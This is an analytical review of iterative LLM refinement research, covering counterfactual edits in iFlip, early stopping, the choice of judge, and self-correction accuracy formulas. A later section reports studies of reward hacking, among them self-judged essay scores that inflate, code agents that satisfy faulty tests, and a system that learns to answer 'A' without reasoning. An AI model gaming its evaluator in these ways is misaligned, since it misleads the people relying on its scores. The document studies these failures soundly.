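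Some of it comes from having more chances. The classifier apparently still decided when to stop in the run without feedback, so one success in six attempts was enough. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the six would work is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁶ = 74%

A generator that fails on a text once is likely to fail on it again, so repeated attempts are not independent. On SNLI premises, where fewer than 30% of first attempts succeeded, OLMo2 reached only 50.8% without feedback.

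The random words are a tougher comparison for the three signals. They raised the average by 5.2 points, a gain Wang and colleagues call modest, while critique raised it by only 3.4 and real attribution scores by only 2.8. Any list of words may prompt the generator to change something it would otherwise have left alone.

The accuracy of the attribution scores also made little difference. Wang and colleagues report that using the most important words rather than the least important ones gave a relative gain of 1.09% in flip rate, which is less than one percentage point, and took 11% fewer edits. They describe the advantage as consistent, but the gain in flip rate depended on the attribution method. The most important words did better with AttnLRP and gradient times input, while the least important words were slightly ahead with SHAP and LIME. The reduction in edits may be the more useful result.

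Wang and colleagues don't state how many texts they used. Most of their published rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests about 500 texts per task. With 500 texts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two flip rates is about 5 points on AG News or SNLI, and about 2.5 points for the averages over all four tasks. This rough estimate treats the results as independent, although each condition probably used the same texts.

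By that estimate, the loop really works better with confidence scores or random words than without feedback, and critique probably helps a little too. The 0.9-point difference between confidence scores and random words could easily be chance. The largest effects are in one task, SNLI premises. Without that task, the loop averages 83.0% with critique and 82.8% with no feedback.

### Why the signals are hard to separate

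The IMDb results contain almost no information about feedback because the first draft usually succeeded. The average number of revisions before the loop stopped was:

| Generator | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.13 | 1.48 | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 | 1.53 | 3.20 | 2.62 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.75 | 2.41 |

With LLaMA3.3, all six versions of iFlip had the same flip rate on IMDb, 99.6%. An average of 0.13 also implies that the great majority of OLMo2's first drafts succeeded, probably 85% or more, compared with 58.5% for FIZLE on the same task. So iFlip's first prompt must be considerably better than FIZLE's, and part of its lead over the other methods does not come from revision.

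SNLI drafts, by contrast, often need revision, but the texts are so short that a list of ten words covers much of them. One pair from the dataset, "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground" and "A man making designs in the dirt outside", has 16 words in total. If the lists draw on both sentences, the ten most important words and the ten least important words must share at least four, and a random list will overlap heavily with either, so it isn't surprising that the lists had similar effects.

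This leaves AG News as the fairest test of attribution. A typical story has about 40 words, so the list covers a quarter of it. Random words had a flip rate of 79.4%. The four attribution methods ranged from 73.0% to 80.2%, and only SHAP did better than random words.

The label-flip rate also counts *any* change of label, although the goal is to reach a particular one. On IMDb, which has only two labels, any change reaches the target label, but on the other datasets it may not. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is "The girl is outside", and the generator has to edit the premise so that the label changes from neutral to contradiction. It wrote that the girl was "inside playing with a pink scooter", which is a contradiction, but the classifier still predicted neutral. Three rounds later the girl was "indoors riding a pink scooter", and the classifier predicted *entailment*, which counts towards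 the flip rate even though it is the wrong label.

The example also shows that an edit can fail even when the generator makes no mistake. The first revision was correct by any ordinary reading, but it failed because of a quirk of this classifier. A critique explaining the logic of contradiction would have added nothing, because the generator needed information about that quirk.

The wording of the prompts is also unclear, because the published confidence and attribution templates are for drafts that already have the target label. A loop that stops at the first success would never need them. If Wang and colleagues used the same wording for failed drafts, they falsely told the generator that those drafts had the target label, whereas in the critique prompt they correctly told it to change the label. The comparison would then favour critique for a reason unrelated to the type of feedback. But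 the good results for confidence would be rather surprising in that case, so they may well have used different wording in the main experiments.

### What made critiques useful

Wang and colleagues also varied the prompt that asks for the critique, using Qwen3. Each variant asked for less of one thing:

| Critique prompt | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.0% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 75.4% |
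| Less specific word suggestions | 98.0% | 79.9% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Less explanation of what the labels mean | 98.5% | 77.4% | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| Less aggressive edits | 94.5% | 71.9% | 51.8% | 77.4% |
| Shorter critique | 98.0% | 74.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

They conclude that critiques work because they are detailed and give the generator something to act on. The results only partly support this. Less specific suggestions did no clear harm on any task, and the flip rate on AG News was higher with them. The variants' rates are consistent with a sample of about 200 texts. At that size, differences of up to about 7 points on AG News and SNLI could be chance, and most of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

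The exception is the shorter critique, which lowered the flip rate on SNLI by 17 points for premises and 33 for hypotheses. Both rates are 42.2%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. With short critiques, Qwen3 did worse on SNLI than with confidence scores. Critique's overall lead came from Qwen3's results on SNLI, so that lead seems to depend on long critiques.

Long critiques may help because they can explain how the premise and hypothesis relate, which a confidence score or a word list can't do. The benefit may instead come from the reasoning itself, since the prompt asks the model to think before it edits and a length limit cuts that thinking short. An experiment could test this by having the generator do the same amount of reasoning before each revision, but without a critique.

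The importance of long critiques may also help explain why critique ranked first here but last in SR-NLE, the system for making explanations more faithful. SR-NLE used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In iFlip, the 7-billion-parameter generator did better with confidence scores than with critique, so small models may write less useful critiques.

The bigger difference is in what the two experiments measured. In SR-NLE's test, the generator can succeed by copying a listed word into its explanation. To change a classifier's label, the generator has to choose a new word, which the list doesn't supply. The rankings don't contradict each other, because identifying the right words completes much more of the first task than of the second.

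### Ratings by people and models

Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate edits of ten AG News stories from 1 to 6, because a high flip rate doesn't show whether the edits make sense. The raters judged whether each edit justified the new label (*completeness*), showed how to reach a different outcome (*overall satisfaction*) and was realistic (*feasibility*).

| Method | Completeness | Overall satisfaction | Feasibility |
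|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip, critique | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The differences are large, and the three raters mostly agreed with each other. But when one FIZLE edit turned a story about a tax bill for manufacturers into one about sports manufacturers, they gave it 6, 3 and 1 for completeness.

Three language models also rated iFlip highest, but by a smaller margin. Their average scores were 4.40 to 4.53 for iFlip and 3.07 to 3.93 for the other two methods. Their prompt included whether each edit had changed the classifier's label, so their ratings partly repeat the flip-rate result. This information may sometimes have been wrong. In a published example, the recorded result is wrong for two edits, one that changed the label and one that didn't.

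These ratings suggest that iFlip with critique writes better edits than the two single-prompt methods, though they cover only ten stories. They can't show that critique was the reason, because the study didn't include iFlip with any other signal or with no feedback.

### Using the edits as training data

*Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on counterfactual edits as a key approach to making language classifiers more robust. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts with and without iFlip's edits. The table shows accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews, human-made counterfactual versions of reviews, AG News, and BBC news stories, which were not in the training data. The attribution rows show the range over the four methods.

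| Training data | IMDb | IMDb counterfactuals | AG News | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| With OLMo2 edits, confidence | 87.9% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| With OLMo2 edits, attribution | 89.3–93.1% | 90.1–90.9% | 77.9–80.3% | 42.5–48.6% |
| With OLMo2 edits, critique | 90.7% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 46.1% |
| With LLaMA3.3 edits, confidence | 91.7% | 90.9% | 83.1% | 66.8% |
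| With LLaMA3.3 edits, attribution | 88.8–92.3% | 90.7–91.2% | 79.7–81.6% | 57.3–59.3% |
| With LLaMA3.3 edits, critique | 91.7% | 90.9% | 81.7% | 69.5% |

For film reviews, the best automatic edits were nearly as useful as human-made ones, which are far more expensive. For news, every set of edits improved accuracy on AG News, but OLMo2's edits made the classifier much worse on BBC stories. The classifier may have learned features of OLMo2's writing that don't carry over to other news.

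The choice of signal seems to matter less than the choice of generator. With OLMo2, edits guided by confidence and critique led to accuracy about 20 points lower on IMDb counterfactuals than edits guided by attribution, even though almost all the edits had changed the label. With LLaMA3.3, the gap disappeared. The gap may therefore reflect chance in training, or some flaw in OLMo2's edits that the flip rate doesn't detect.

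Accuracy on SNLI was between 37.5% and 44.1% with OLMo2's edits to hypotheses, compared with 40.9% without edits and 58.4% with human edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many of iFlip's edits had wrong labels, which fits its lower success rate on that dataset. In the scooter example, BERT labelled a clear contradiction as an entailment, which shows how a label could be wrong even when the generator's edit is correct.

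### Edits that explain a model's own predictions

In iFlip, a critique is one model's estimate of how another model classifies text. The estimate might be more accurate if the generator and the classifier were the same model. Researchers have tested this with *self-generated counterfactual explanations*, in which a model makes a prediction and then edits the input so that it would predict something else. The researchers then give the model the edited input to see whether its prediction changes as intended.

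Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a version in which they could measure exactly how large an edit was necessary. They described people or houses by two to four features and had seven models make yes-or-no predictions. For one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 education levels, the researchers could collect the model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations and find the smallest change that would reverse a given prediction.

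They measured the size of a change by averaging the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range. If z is the original case, z′ is the model's edit and z* is the nearest case with the opposite prediction, then

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where d is the size of the change. An edit is *valid* if it reverses the prediction, and a valid edit with an excess distance of zero is as small as possible.

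When the prompt didn't ask for small changes, the edits on the income task were valid 97% of the time but often far too large. Edits by OpenAI's o3 were always valid on all three tasks, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of cases where o3 had to make a house more expensive, it chose the largest value of every feature (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet), which shows almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

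When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models overcorrected, and average validity on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found a smallest valid edit only 15% of the time, up from 3% with the ordinary prompt.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed edits. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. Llama 3.3's predictions were stable, and 91% of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The models instead seem to have lacked knowledge of their own behaviour. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, it never explicitly tried to predict its own response, and it often wrote as if the classifier were some other model. Instructions to predict its own response raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

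If a model can't locate its own decision boundary, its critiques probably contain little precise information about BERT's. This is a reason to let the classifier test each edit, as iFlip does. Suppose education is fixed and the prediction changes at a single unknown age in an 80-year range. A program could narrow the boundary to a range of about 2.5 years in five attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, using only pass or fail results. Text has no such order to search, but test results can still make up for a model's poor self-knowledge.

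An edit has to be tested independently of the conversation that produced it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets and compared predictions made in a new conversation with predictions made while the original answer and the request for an edit were still in the prompt. On grade-school mathematics, most models produced valid edits less than 10% of the time in a new conversation, but significantly more often when the earlier messages were present. Those messages contain the target answer, so the model may just be repeating it. A loop in which a model checks its own edits in the same conversation could therefore accept many that don't work.

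In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed one number, which made the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26, which was neither the correct answer nor the target.

Models do better on simpler text tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and a two-label version of SNLI. The label-flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-72B reversed its own prediction for 94% of film reviews and 94% of sentence pairs. These models still had only one attempt each.

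In another condition, the model first listed the words behind its prediction and then changed only some of those. This produced smaller edits in most cases and concentrated them on words people had marked as evidence. In the figures Kalyvas and colleagues report, the flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons and slightly higher on average (62.9% to 61.8%), although they describe the method as lowering it. It did lower the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Word lists, like attribution scores in iFlip, seem better at keeping edits small than at making them succeed.

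The effect of size didn't appear in iFlip, where LLaMA3.3-70B did about as well as OLMo2-7B. A likely reason is that the classifier in iFlip's main experiments was BERT, and a better generator can't stop BERT from misclassifying a sensible edit. When the same model edits and classifies, a larger one probably improves at both. It interprets the edited text more as a person would, so an edit that makes sense usually works.

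## Stopping rules and the choice of evaluator

Once a draft is right, another revision can only leave it right or make it wrong. A loop with a reliable evaluator should therefore return the first draft the evaluator accepts, a rule called *early stopping*. Without this rule, the loop revises for a fixed number of rounds and returns the last draft.

### What happens without early stopping

Wang and colleagues tested iFlip with OLMo2-7B and without early stopping, so the generator kept revising even after a draft had changed BERT's label. The attribution rows below show averages across the four methods.

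| Feedback | Early stopping | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Yes | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| Confidence | No | 67.7% | 50.7% | 34.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Attribution | Yes | 97.3% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Attribution | No | 89.7% | 59.2% | 33.8% | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| Critique | Yes | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
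| Critique | No | 98.0% | 54.8% | 38.7% | 54.6% | 61.5% |

Removing early stopping lowered the mean by 17 to 29 points, while the three feedback signals differed by only about 3 points when early stopping was used. With early stopping and no feedback, the loop reached 74.8%, well above the results for every signal without early stopping. On IMDb, forced revision with confidence scores probably left fewer successes than the first drafts had.

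The confidence and attribution templates include an instruction to reduce edits, which may explain part of the fall in flip rate, since following it could move a successful text back across BERT's decision boundary. With critique, where the prompt includes an instruction to change the label, the flip rate barely fell on IMDb. But it fell by 19 to 25 points on the other tasks, so the templates can't explain all of the fall.

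Early stopping also matters when small models revise computer programs. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 3-billion-parameter model that revised its programs after seeing the error messages. The first drafts solved 69 of 164 problems. With early stopping, the total rose to 99 after three rounds. Without it, the three rounds had net effects of −6, −7 and −22 problems, and revision broke 43 of the 69 programs that had worked at first. A model specialised in code broke fewer, 19 of 132. These counts come from single runs.

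Both experiments make early stopping look better than it is, because the same evaluator ended the loop and scored the result. A programmer's own tests may miss errors that a fuller set would catch, in which case the loop would stop on a faulty program.

### Keeping the best draft so far

Later rounds do harm only because iFlip returns the last draft. If iFlip ran all its rounds but saved every draft that BERT accepted, it would succeed on the same texts as with early stopping. It could then return the accepted draft closest to the original, which might be a smaller edit than the first one accepted.

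This is *best-so-far selection*. If s(x_k) is the evaluator's score for draft k, the loop returns

x* = the draft x_k with the highest s(x_k), for k = 0, 1, …, K

*SPLICE* (2026) applies the idea to prompts that a model revises over many rounds. It includes a proof that the leading candidate's score never falls if the system keeps the best candidate and reuses its recorded score. The proof covers only the score, so if the evaluator overrates a bad draft, the system will keep it over better drafts with lower scores.

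Choosing among drafts seems to help little when the evaluator is a trained judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had judge models criticise a response over up to nine revisions and then choose among all the drafts. This was consistently but only slightly better than taking the last draft. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, the judges chose the original response more often than any single revision. Refinement did not clearly beat both the original response and the best of ten independent ones on any dataset. Many critiques focused on style, and some judges gave high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow.

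A compromise is to compare each revision with the previous draft and stop when the revision is no better. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the results of such a loop above those of revision without a judge in up to 72.5% of comparisons. The advantage was small after one or two rounds and grew as revision without a judge continued.

### How many rounds to allow

With early stopping, raising the limit K can add successes but can't undo any. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with flip@k, the share of texts with at least one success within k rounds. This share kept rising up to 15 rounds, but most of the gain came early.

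The drawback of more rounds is larger edits. With LLaMA3.3-70B and written critique, similarity to the original text fell faster after the fourth round, and Wang and colleagues suggest a K of 3 or 4 where closeness to the original matters. Changes can accumulate because each revision starts from the latest draft. The texts that remain after four rounds are also the hardest, and may need larger changes.

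A larger K also gives an unreliable evaluator more chances to accept a bad draft. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, independently each time. If all six drafts of a text are bad, the chance that it accepts one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ = 26%

Many tasks have no classifier or test to end the loop, so researchers have tried letting a language model decide when to stop. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents answer a question and then revise after seeing each other's answers. Accuracy rarely improved in later rounds, and the agents sometimes discarded correct answers. Letting a model decide when to stop, after at least two rounds, gave nearly the same performance at 49% of the cost. Stopping when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds worked less well, as did stopping based on the model's confidence.

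A model can also stop too soon. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that when Self-Refine uses its own feedback to decide when to stop, the loop ends after one check on most questions because the model accepts its first draft. Requiring a minimum number of revisions would prevent this, but it would risk making good first drafts worse.

Another option is to stop when the drafts stop changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that repeatedly refined texts change a lot at first and then settle, and proposes stopping once the changes stay small for several rounds. A text can settle on a bad version, so *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) stops the loop only when the draft's meaning has stopped changing and a separate quality score has stopped improving.

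### Edits that satisfy only one classifier

Early stopping makes the result depend on the evaluator's particular errors, because the loop ends the first time the evaluator wrongly accepts an edit. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by running RoBERTa, a related classifier, on edits made for BERT. They also ran iFlip with RoBERTa deciding when to stop. The table lists flip rates for LLaMA3.3-70B with confidence feedback and for FIZLE, which uses a single plain prompt and no classifier.

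| Source of confidence score | Classifier that stops the loop | Final judge | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | BERT | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| BERT | BERT | RoBERTa | 94.4% | 80.4% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 99.5% | 89.6% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 100% | 88.0% | 66.5% | 83.0% |
| None (FIZLE) | None | BERT | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
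| None (FIZLE) | None | RoBERTa | 95.6% | 34.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

Most of the edits made for BERT also worked on RoBERTa, with the flip rate falling by 5 points on film reviews and 9 points on news. The drop was sometimes larger with weaker generators. With OLMo2, the flip rate on SNLI premises fell from 66.0% to 44.0%.

On SNLI, iFlip's lead depends on BERT being the judge. When RoBERTa judged instead, iFlip's edits with LLaMA3.3 did slightly better, but the plain prompt's edits improved far more and overtook them. On premises, FIZLE beat every version of iFlip made for BERT, with all three generators. A likely reason is that BERT rejects many sensible edits, like the one that moved the girl with the pink scooter indoors, and the loop then replaces them with worse ones, which can do as much damage as accepting a bad edit.

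Wang and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that early stopping is the primary driver of transfer between classifiers. They argue that it prevents the generator from overfitting to one decision boundary, but none of their transfer tests removes early stopping, so they have no baseline for comparison. They also cite Causal What-Ifs as a method with early stopping, although they state elsewhere that it has none. The pattern they point to is a fall in flip rates on the new classifier, which is hardly evidence of good transfer.

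In the second and third rows of the table, however, BERT supplied the confidence score both times, and letting RoBERTa stop the loop raised the flip rate on RoBERTa by between 2 and 14 points. Changing the source of the score as well changed the rate by less than 2 points. Early stopping seems to fit the edits to whichever classifier stops the loop. It may still help transfer indirectly, by preserving more successes. Running RoBERTa on the edits from the loop without early stopping would test that.

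### Which judge to use

BERT's own prediction is the right test for an edit meant to explain BERT, but an edit used as training data needs the label a person would give it.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared 15 judge models with 90 people on edits by five generators. For each type of judge, they divided the number of times it came closest to the human flip rate by the number of times it was furthest away. The ratio was 2.17 for judges that came from a different model family than the generator and had not been trained on the dataset. It was 0.54 for BERT and RoBERTa, which also came from a different family but had been trained on the dataset. These two were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts, so accuracy there is a poor guide to how well a model judges edits.

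BERT's estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. For one generator, Qwen2.5-7B with FIZLE's method, people found that 80.0% of the news edits had changed the topic, while BERT's figure was 35.4%. For sentences from film reviews, the corresponding rate was 62.2% according to people and 85.0% according to BERT. Even the best judges differed from people by 22.8 points on average, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fully automatic pipelines for training data may be inadequate.

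The size of that gap is uncertain. People rated only 45 edits for each combination of generator and dataset, so sampling error alone could account for 10 points or more. On SNLI, the human flip rate was exactly 100% for all ten combinations of generator and method, which is odd because the raters agreed only moderately with each other. The study also compares overall rates, so a judge could match the human rate while disagreeing with people about which edits worked. The ranking of judges is suggestive, but agreement on individual texts would be better evidence.

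### Scores that rise while quality does not

An evaluator's mistakes matter more when a generator repeatedly revises its output to raise the evaluator's score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed this with college application essays. One model served as both author and judge for five rounds. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes. Three people also scored each version by the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

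With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now very old.

GPT-3.5's weakness as a judge does not fully explain the gap between its scores and the human ones, because a second copy that saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

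Later work has found the problem beyond essays, in code. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly revise code to raise its score. In 73.8% of runs on the KernelBench benchmark and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, the measured score improved without a gain on the real task. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models often change their programs to satisfy faulty tests given as feedback.

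The same thing can happen to instructions that a system revises and reuses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### Comparing the remedies

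The simplest remedy is to use a final judge that has not seen the conversation. In the essay experiment, this removed most of the score inflation, even though the judge was the same model. It would not help where the judge makes errors from the start, as BERT does on SNLI. The final judge has to be a different model in those cases.

Different models can share errors too, so adding judges does not necessarily add independent evidence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models to satisfy a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate on grade-school mathematics rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. This is probably close to a worst case, because training applies more pressure to satisfy the judge than a few rounds of revision do.

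A held-out evaluator gives better evidence as long as it plays no part in the refinement loop. Wahi points out that even summary results leak information if they repeatedly influence which version the system keeps or when it stops. RoBERTa is a held-out judge in the second row of the transfer table but not in the third, so the third row's higher flip rates don't show that the edits were better. Wahi also distinguishes new test cases from a new evaluator. New cases show whether a system has memorised the old ones, but they don't correct a judge's bias.

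Limits on edit size would have stopped iFlip from rewriting the Gold Fields takeover as a story about a worldwide debate. They do little about an evaluator's quirks, because the easiest way to exploit one may be a tiny edit, such as inserting "sports" before "quarter". Wahi illustrates the general point with a calculation over five possible outputs, one of which is common, poor and overrated by the evaluator. Even a tightly restricted search lowered true quality from 0.31 to 0.04, while the evaluator's score reached 0.87.

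Stopping earlier limits how far refinement optimizes for the evaluator's score, but a flat score is an unreliable signal to stop, since quality can start to fall while the score is still rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the related case of picking the highest-scoring of many samples, and proposes tuning how strongly the system follows the score. According to Wahi, this tuning needs an independent measure of quality.

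Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, treat when to stop and which version to return as separate decisions. Their method is for prompts and other instructions that a system revises and tests on many tasks. For each task, let X be 1 if the new version fixes a failure, −1 if it causes one and 0 if nothing changes. Evidence that revision has stopped being worthwhile accumulates as

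W = Π [1 + λ(ε − X)]

where the product runs over tasks and rounds, ε is the smallest gain worth having (0.01 in the experiments), and λ sets how strongly each result counts. The method calculates W from every possible starting round and stops when the largest value reaches 20. With λ = 0.4 and 200 tasks on which nothing changes, W grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round and passes 20 in the fourth. The system then returns the version from just before the starting round that gives the largest W.

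On the SearchQA question set, the stopping rule ended the loop at round 4 of 40 and used 91.6% fewer tokens. Accuracy on new questions was 82.4%, against 82.0% for the full run. On a mathematics benchmark, the full run eventually adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised its score because "A" was so often correct. The stopping rule ended the loop at round 8, before that happened, and returned the version from round 1. It stopped because real improvement had already ended, not because it detected the exploit, so it could have failed to prevent an exploit that appeared while the system was still improving.

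## How accuracy changes over repeated rounds

Without a reliable evaluator, a loop revises right answers along with wrong ones, so each round can introduce errors as well as fix them. Two probabilities describe these effects. The *retention rate* is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and the *repair rate* is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls them the Confidence Level (CL) and the Critique Score (CS), respectively.

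### The recurrence and its limit

Let Acc_0 be the share of first answers that are right. After one revision, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the model repaired:

Acc_1 = Acc_0 · CL + (1 − Acc_0) · CS

If both rates stay the same, this step repeats in every round:

Acc_t = (CL − CS) · Acc_(t−1) + CS

Accuracy stops changing when Acc_t equals Acc_(t−1). Calling that level U and solving for it gives

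U = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting U from both sides of the recurrence leaves Acc_t − U = a · (Acc_(t−1) − U), where a = CL − CS. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from U by a, and after t rounds

Acc_t = U − a^t · (U − Acc_0)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and called U an upper bound. Revision helps only if Acc_0 is less than U, and U is an upper bound only in that case. A model that starts above U loses accuracy until it reaches U.

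The same condition can be written as CS / (1 − CL) > Acc_0 / (1 − Acc_0). In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng propose using it to decide whether to run another round.

### Two models on the same problems

The 2024 experiments include GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues prompted revisions by simply asking the question again. The two models below are old and are only illustrations. The figures from round 2 onwards are calculated from the formula.

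| | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| Retention rate | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Repair rate | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy after round 1 | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| Predicted after round 2 | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| Predicted after round 5 | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Limit, U | 84.4% | 88.2% |

Out of every 100 problems, Llama3-8B changed about 6 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 13 wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers, changing only 3 to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with just 6.4 wrong answers and corrected 1.5 of them.

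The value of a determines how quickly accuracy approaches its limit, U. For Llama3-8B, a is 0.468, so each round removes more than half of the remaining distance. For GPT-4 Turbo, a is 0.729, so each round removes about a quarter. DeepSeek-7B is an extreme case. It hardly ever changed its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a retention rate of 98.7% and a repair rate of 1.3%, so it would need about 26 rounds to cover half the distance to its limit.

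The limit U for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain because the repair rate is based on only about 96 wrong answers, out of the 1,500 that Yang and colleagues sampled (three for each of 500 problems). With a 95% margin of error on that rate alone, U could be anywhere from 83% to 91%. That whole range is below the initial accuracy of 93.6%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the final figure.

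### Why accurate models have more to lose

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how quickly the break-even repair rate rises with first-answer accuracy. At 75% accuracy, a model has to repair wrong answers at 3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio is 19, so a model that spoils more than about 5.3% of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

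A higher repair rate therefore doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers but spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.6%.

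Accuracy can also rise sharply even when revision makes many correct answers wrong. In Zhang's test on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0%, but 19.1% of its initially correct answers became wrong. The 17.4% starting point probably reflects the prompt or output settings more than the model's ability, since the older Llama3-8B started at 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' test. Revision may have recovered accuracy that a better first prompt would have produced.

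Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate the rates at which a model spoils correct answers and repairs wrong ones. Reitich illustrates this with Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4, which fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200. The model could have spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired none of its 9 errors, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9. By the formula, the accuracy it approaches over repeated rounds could be anything from 0% to 92%.

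### The trade-off between retaining and repairing

Prompts can change both rates, usually in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues compared three prompts with Llama3-8B. In the neutral prompt, they repeated the question. In the confidence prompt, they told the model that its answer was probably right. In the critical prompt, they wrote, "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." The limits are calculated from the published rates.

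| Task and first-answer accuracy | Prompt | Retention | Repair | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 71.0% | Neutral | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84.4% |
| | Confidence | 93.5% | 32.9% | 83.5% |
| | Critical | 77.7% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| MMLU, 62.2% | Neutral | 94.9% | 13.1% | 72.0% |
| | Confidence | 99.0% | 2.0% | 66.7% |
| | Critical | 71.1% | 36.0% | 55.5% |
| BoolQ, 62.3% | Neutral | 86.0% | 29.8% | 68.0% |
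| | Confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 69.5% |
| | Critical | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.8% |

The published repair rate for the critical prompt on MMLU is 26.0%, but the change and the average printed beside it both imply 36.0%, so the table uses 36.0%.

The critical prompt had the highest repair rate on all three tasks, but its limit was below the starting accuracy on each. On GSM8K, it raised the repair rate by only 3 points and lowered retention by 14. Zhang found a similar pattern with 11 newer models on BoolQ. All five revision prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. More forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

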